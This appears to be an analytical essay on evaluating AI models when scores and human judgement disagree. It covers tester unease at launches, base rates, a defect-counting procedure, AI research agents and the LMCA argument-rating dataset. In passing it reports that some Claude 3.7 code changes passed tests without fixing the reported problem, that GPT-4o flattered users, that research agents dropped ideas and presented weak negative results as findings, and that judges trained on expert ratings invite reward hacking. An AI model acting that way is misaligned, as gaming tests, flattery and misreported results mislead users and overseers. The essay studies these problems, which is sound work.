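In one case from No More Marking's essay assessments, teachers wrongly marked down a good piece of writing because it was badly handwritten. They were responding to a real feature of the page, but one irrelevant to the quality of the writing. The AI judged only the words, so the handwriting couldn't affect its verdict in the same way.

The scores are the better guide here because the teachers' low opinion came from the wrong cause, and the AI judge was measuring something close to the target quality. An AI judge that measured neatness would have given the piece a low score too. The example is a single piece of writing, and the company itself decided who was right, so it shows that experienced readers can be misled but not how often.

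Reactions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet are harder to classify. Lambert reported in May 2025 that many programmers still thought it worse than the preceding version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it invented things and behaved oddly. But METR's maintainers accepted more changes from Claude 3.7 than from Claude 3.5, even though more of Claude 3.7's changes passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. So the programmers may have been right about a particular fault but wrong about which model was better overall. METR may also have tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 than the one the programmers preferred, which would make the comparison less direct.

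### The hindsight problem

OpenAI disclosed the testers' unease over GPT-4o because the launch went badly, and would have had little reason to do so if users had been happy with the update. Lambert says that models that feel odd are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, or whether anything is.

Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, ten of which have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about eight of the ten faulty updates, but also about 27 of the 90 sound ones.

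| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Testers satisfied | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

These testers catch 80% of the faulty updates, but when they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is faulty is only 8 in 35, or 23%. If the company blocked every update they felt uneasy about, it would hold back more than three sound ones for each faulty one it stopped. That might be worth doing if the faults could push someone into a mental health crisis, but not if they were only irritating.

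Ignoring the testers would also be a mistake, because an update that makes them uneasy is about seven times as likely to be faulty as one that doesn't (23% against 3%). Their unease is a good reason to investigate, which usually costs much less than a cancelled update or a bad launch.

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no real ones. A company could collect real figures by having testers write down their concerns before they see any scores, then recording how each launch went. After a few dozen updates, it would know how well its testers' concerns predicted problems.

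### What to do about a conflict

Suppose users prefer a chatbot's new version to the old one in 54% of comparisons, but two experienced testers say the new version feels wrong. The team starts by collecting the conversations that bothered the testers and checking how the metric scored them. It may find a simple error, such as a program that counted an abandoned conversation as a success. It should also check whether the metric shares a source with the training reward, as OpenAI's user ratings did.

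Next, the team gives the disputed conversations to fresh readers, mixed with the old version's replies to the same prompts. The readers shouldn't know which version wrote what, or what the testers said. They should see whole conversations, because a reply that looks kind on its own may be the fifth in a row to agree with a bad plan. If the fresh readers prefer the new version and see nothing wrong, the complaint is weaker but not refuted, because they may like flattery as much as the users did.

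The team then turns the unease into a named defect, which it can do by open coding the testers' and readers' notes. "Feels off" might become "praises a risky plan without mentioning the main risk". Someone who never heard the original complaint should be able to apply the definition. If several careful attempts produce only "I don't like the tone", the testers may be reacting to a change of style.

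After naming the defect, the team counts it in a random sample of conversations from each version. Suppose it finds the defect in 9 of 300 old conversations and 36 of 300 new ones. The rate has risen from 3% to 12%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 5 to 13 percentage points, so the testers were right. If the new version had 11 cases instead of 36, the increase would be less than one point, and chance could easily explain it. But the true increase could still be as large as three or four points, so a team worried about a dangerous defect would need a larger sample. It should also sample separately from the conversations where the defect would matter most, such as requests for personal advice, because a large increase there could go unnoticed among thousands of questions about spreadsheets.

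Before counting the defect, the team should decide how large an increase would stop the launch. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can keep asking for another sample. If the defect has become more common and it matters, the team adds it to the launch tests and fixes the model. It should then check the fix on new conversations, both by counting the defect and by having someone read them. If the defect is no more common, or is harmless, the team dismisses the complaint and records why.

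This procedure would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI had already named the defect and written a rule against it, and within two days of the full rollout it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. But the procedure could still have failed if the testers had described only the change in style and nobody had looked further. When testers are still uneasy but can't say why, a small trial with volunteers who know they are testing something gives the team more time to find out.

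### Research that is too slow to sample

Counting a defect in 300 conversations is practical. It is less practical for research, because one project may take days and produce a single paper, and very few people know enough about the question to judge it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for judges who knew enough to assess the work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and more for running experiments. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

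The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas close to those in the original papers, then abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented the weak negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Such bias is a less likely explanation for the rejections because the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections over dozens of revisions and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers can't show how often agents fail at research, and newer models have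 since come out.

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers both kinds of work. METR rates each task by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

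One of the open-ended tasks was designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings may be compatible, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using.

Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on tasks like this to remain difficult to establish. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. The staff's standard could also rise as they see better designs, which would hide some of the improvement.

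### Rating philosophical arguments

In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The dataset was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), since that was one of the five tasks METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) describes LMCA, a dataset built for questions that have no known answer and no accepted method of finding one. Each item contains a position and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, how correct and clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it sticks to one issue. They also give it an overall rating.

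One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the "ought" enters with the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1. They could agree about both critiques without settling whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

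To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compare its ratings with an expert's for every pair of critiques of the same position:

error = sum of the expert's rating gaps for pairs the model puts in the wrong order ÷ number of pairs

If an expert rates three critiques 1, 0.3 and 0, and the model swaps the last two, its error is 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.1. Swapping an excellent critique with a terrible one adds more error than swapping two similar ones. In 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

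The LMCA dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 expert ratings, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Its leaderboard scores each model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. LMCA estimates that even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.85, because the experts disagree with one another.

When experts' ratings in LMCA differ widely, they discuss why, and anyone who has overlooked something can add a new rating. The original rating stays in the data, so others can see how much the discussion changed the ratings. The main rater, Emery Cooper, also reviewed her biggest disagreements with the strongest model judges. That can catch her mistakes, but it could also pull her ratings towards those models' views. This matters because she rated nearly every critique in the 2025 version, and its model ranking used only her ratings.

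A model could also do well on LMCA for the wrong reasons. Most of the model-written critiques are weak, while nearly all the long ones by the researchers are strong, so a judge could score well by recognising the writer's style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. Before training on the experts' ratings, Qwen gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the very bad critiques written by models and 10% of the equally bad ones written by people. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

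The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't just memorised phrases, though it could still have learned some other superficial sign of quality. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem if anyone uses such a judge to train a model to argue.

### Is the gap lasting?

Kapoor and colleagues cite the two rejected papers as evidence of a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. Such a gap could plausibly last because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length judged critiques hardly any better when they did so. Their best guess was that practice on mathematics and coding hadn't carried over. Epoch AI similarly warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming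 and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Data from inside companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks at OpenAI and Google that models could complete 80% of the time with estimates based on benchmark scores and METR's trend. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference is expected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, and that its figures are closer to what a newcomer could do in the time than to what an experienced employee could. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's task lengths as hours of ordinary office work, but it doesn't show that models have stopped improving at that work.

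There is also evidence of rapid gains on both kinds of task. Models kept improving quickly on METR's checkable tasks, and within a year METR also judged the models' evaluation designs more favourably. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 on a small set of LMCA critiques, compared with GPT-5's 0.080 in 2025, though the two models rated different sets. Longer training on experts' ratings cut Qwen's error on one test set from 0.111 to 0.053, so some training is possible without answer keys. In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed help once, when it could no longer locate some login details it had stored.

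The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because models can improve at both kinds of work while the gap in performance widens. The evidence for improvement on open-ended tasks is fairly good. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because nobody has measured both kinds of work on the same scale, and a verdict of "borderline above the bar" can't be compared with a task length in hours. The evidence that the gap will last is weaker still, because the comparisons of open-ended work cover little more than a year.

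Even the newest results don't settle this. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. It would help to mix in some of the old agents' papers without telling the reviewers which are which, so that a change in the scores couldn't come from a change in the reviewers' standards.
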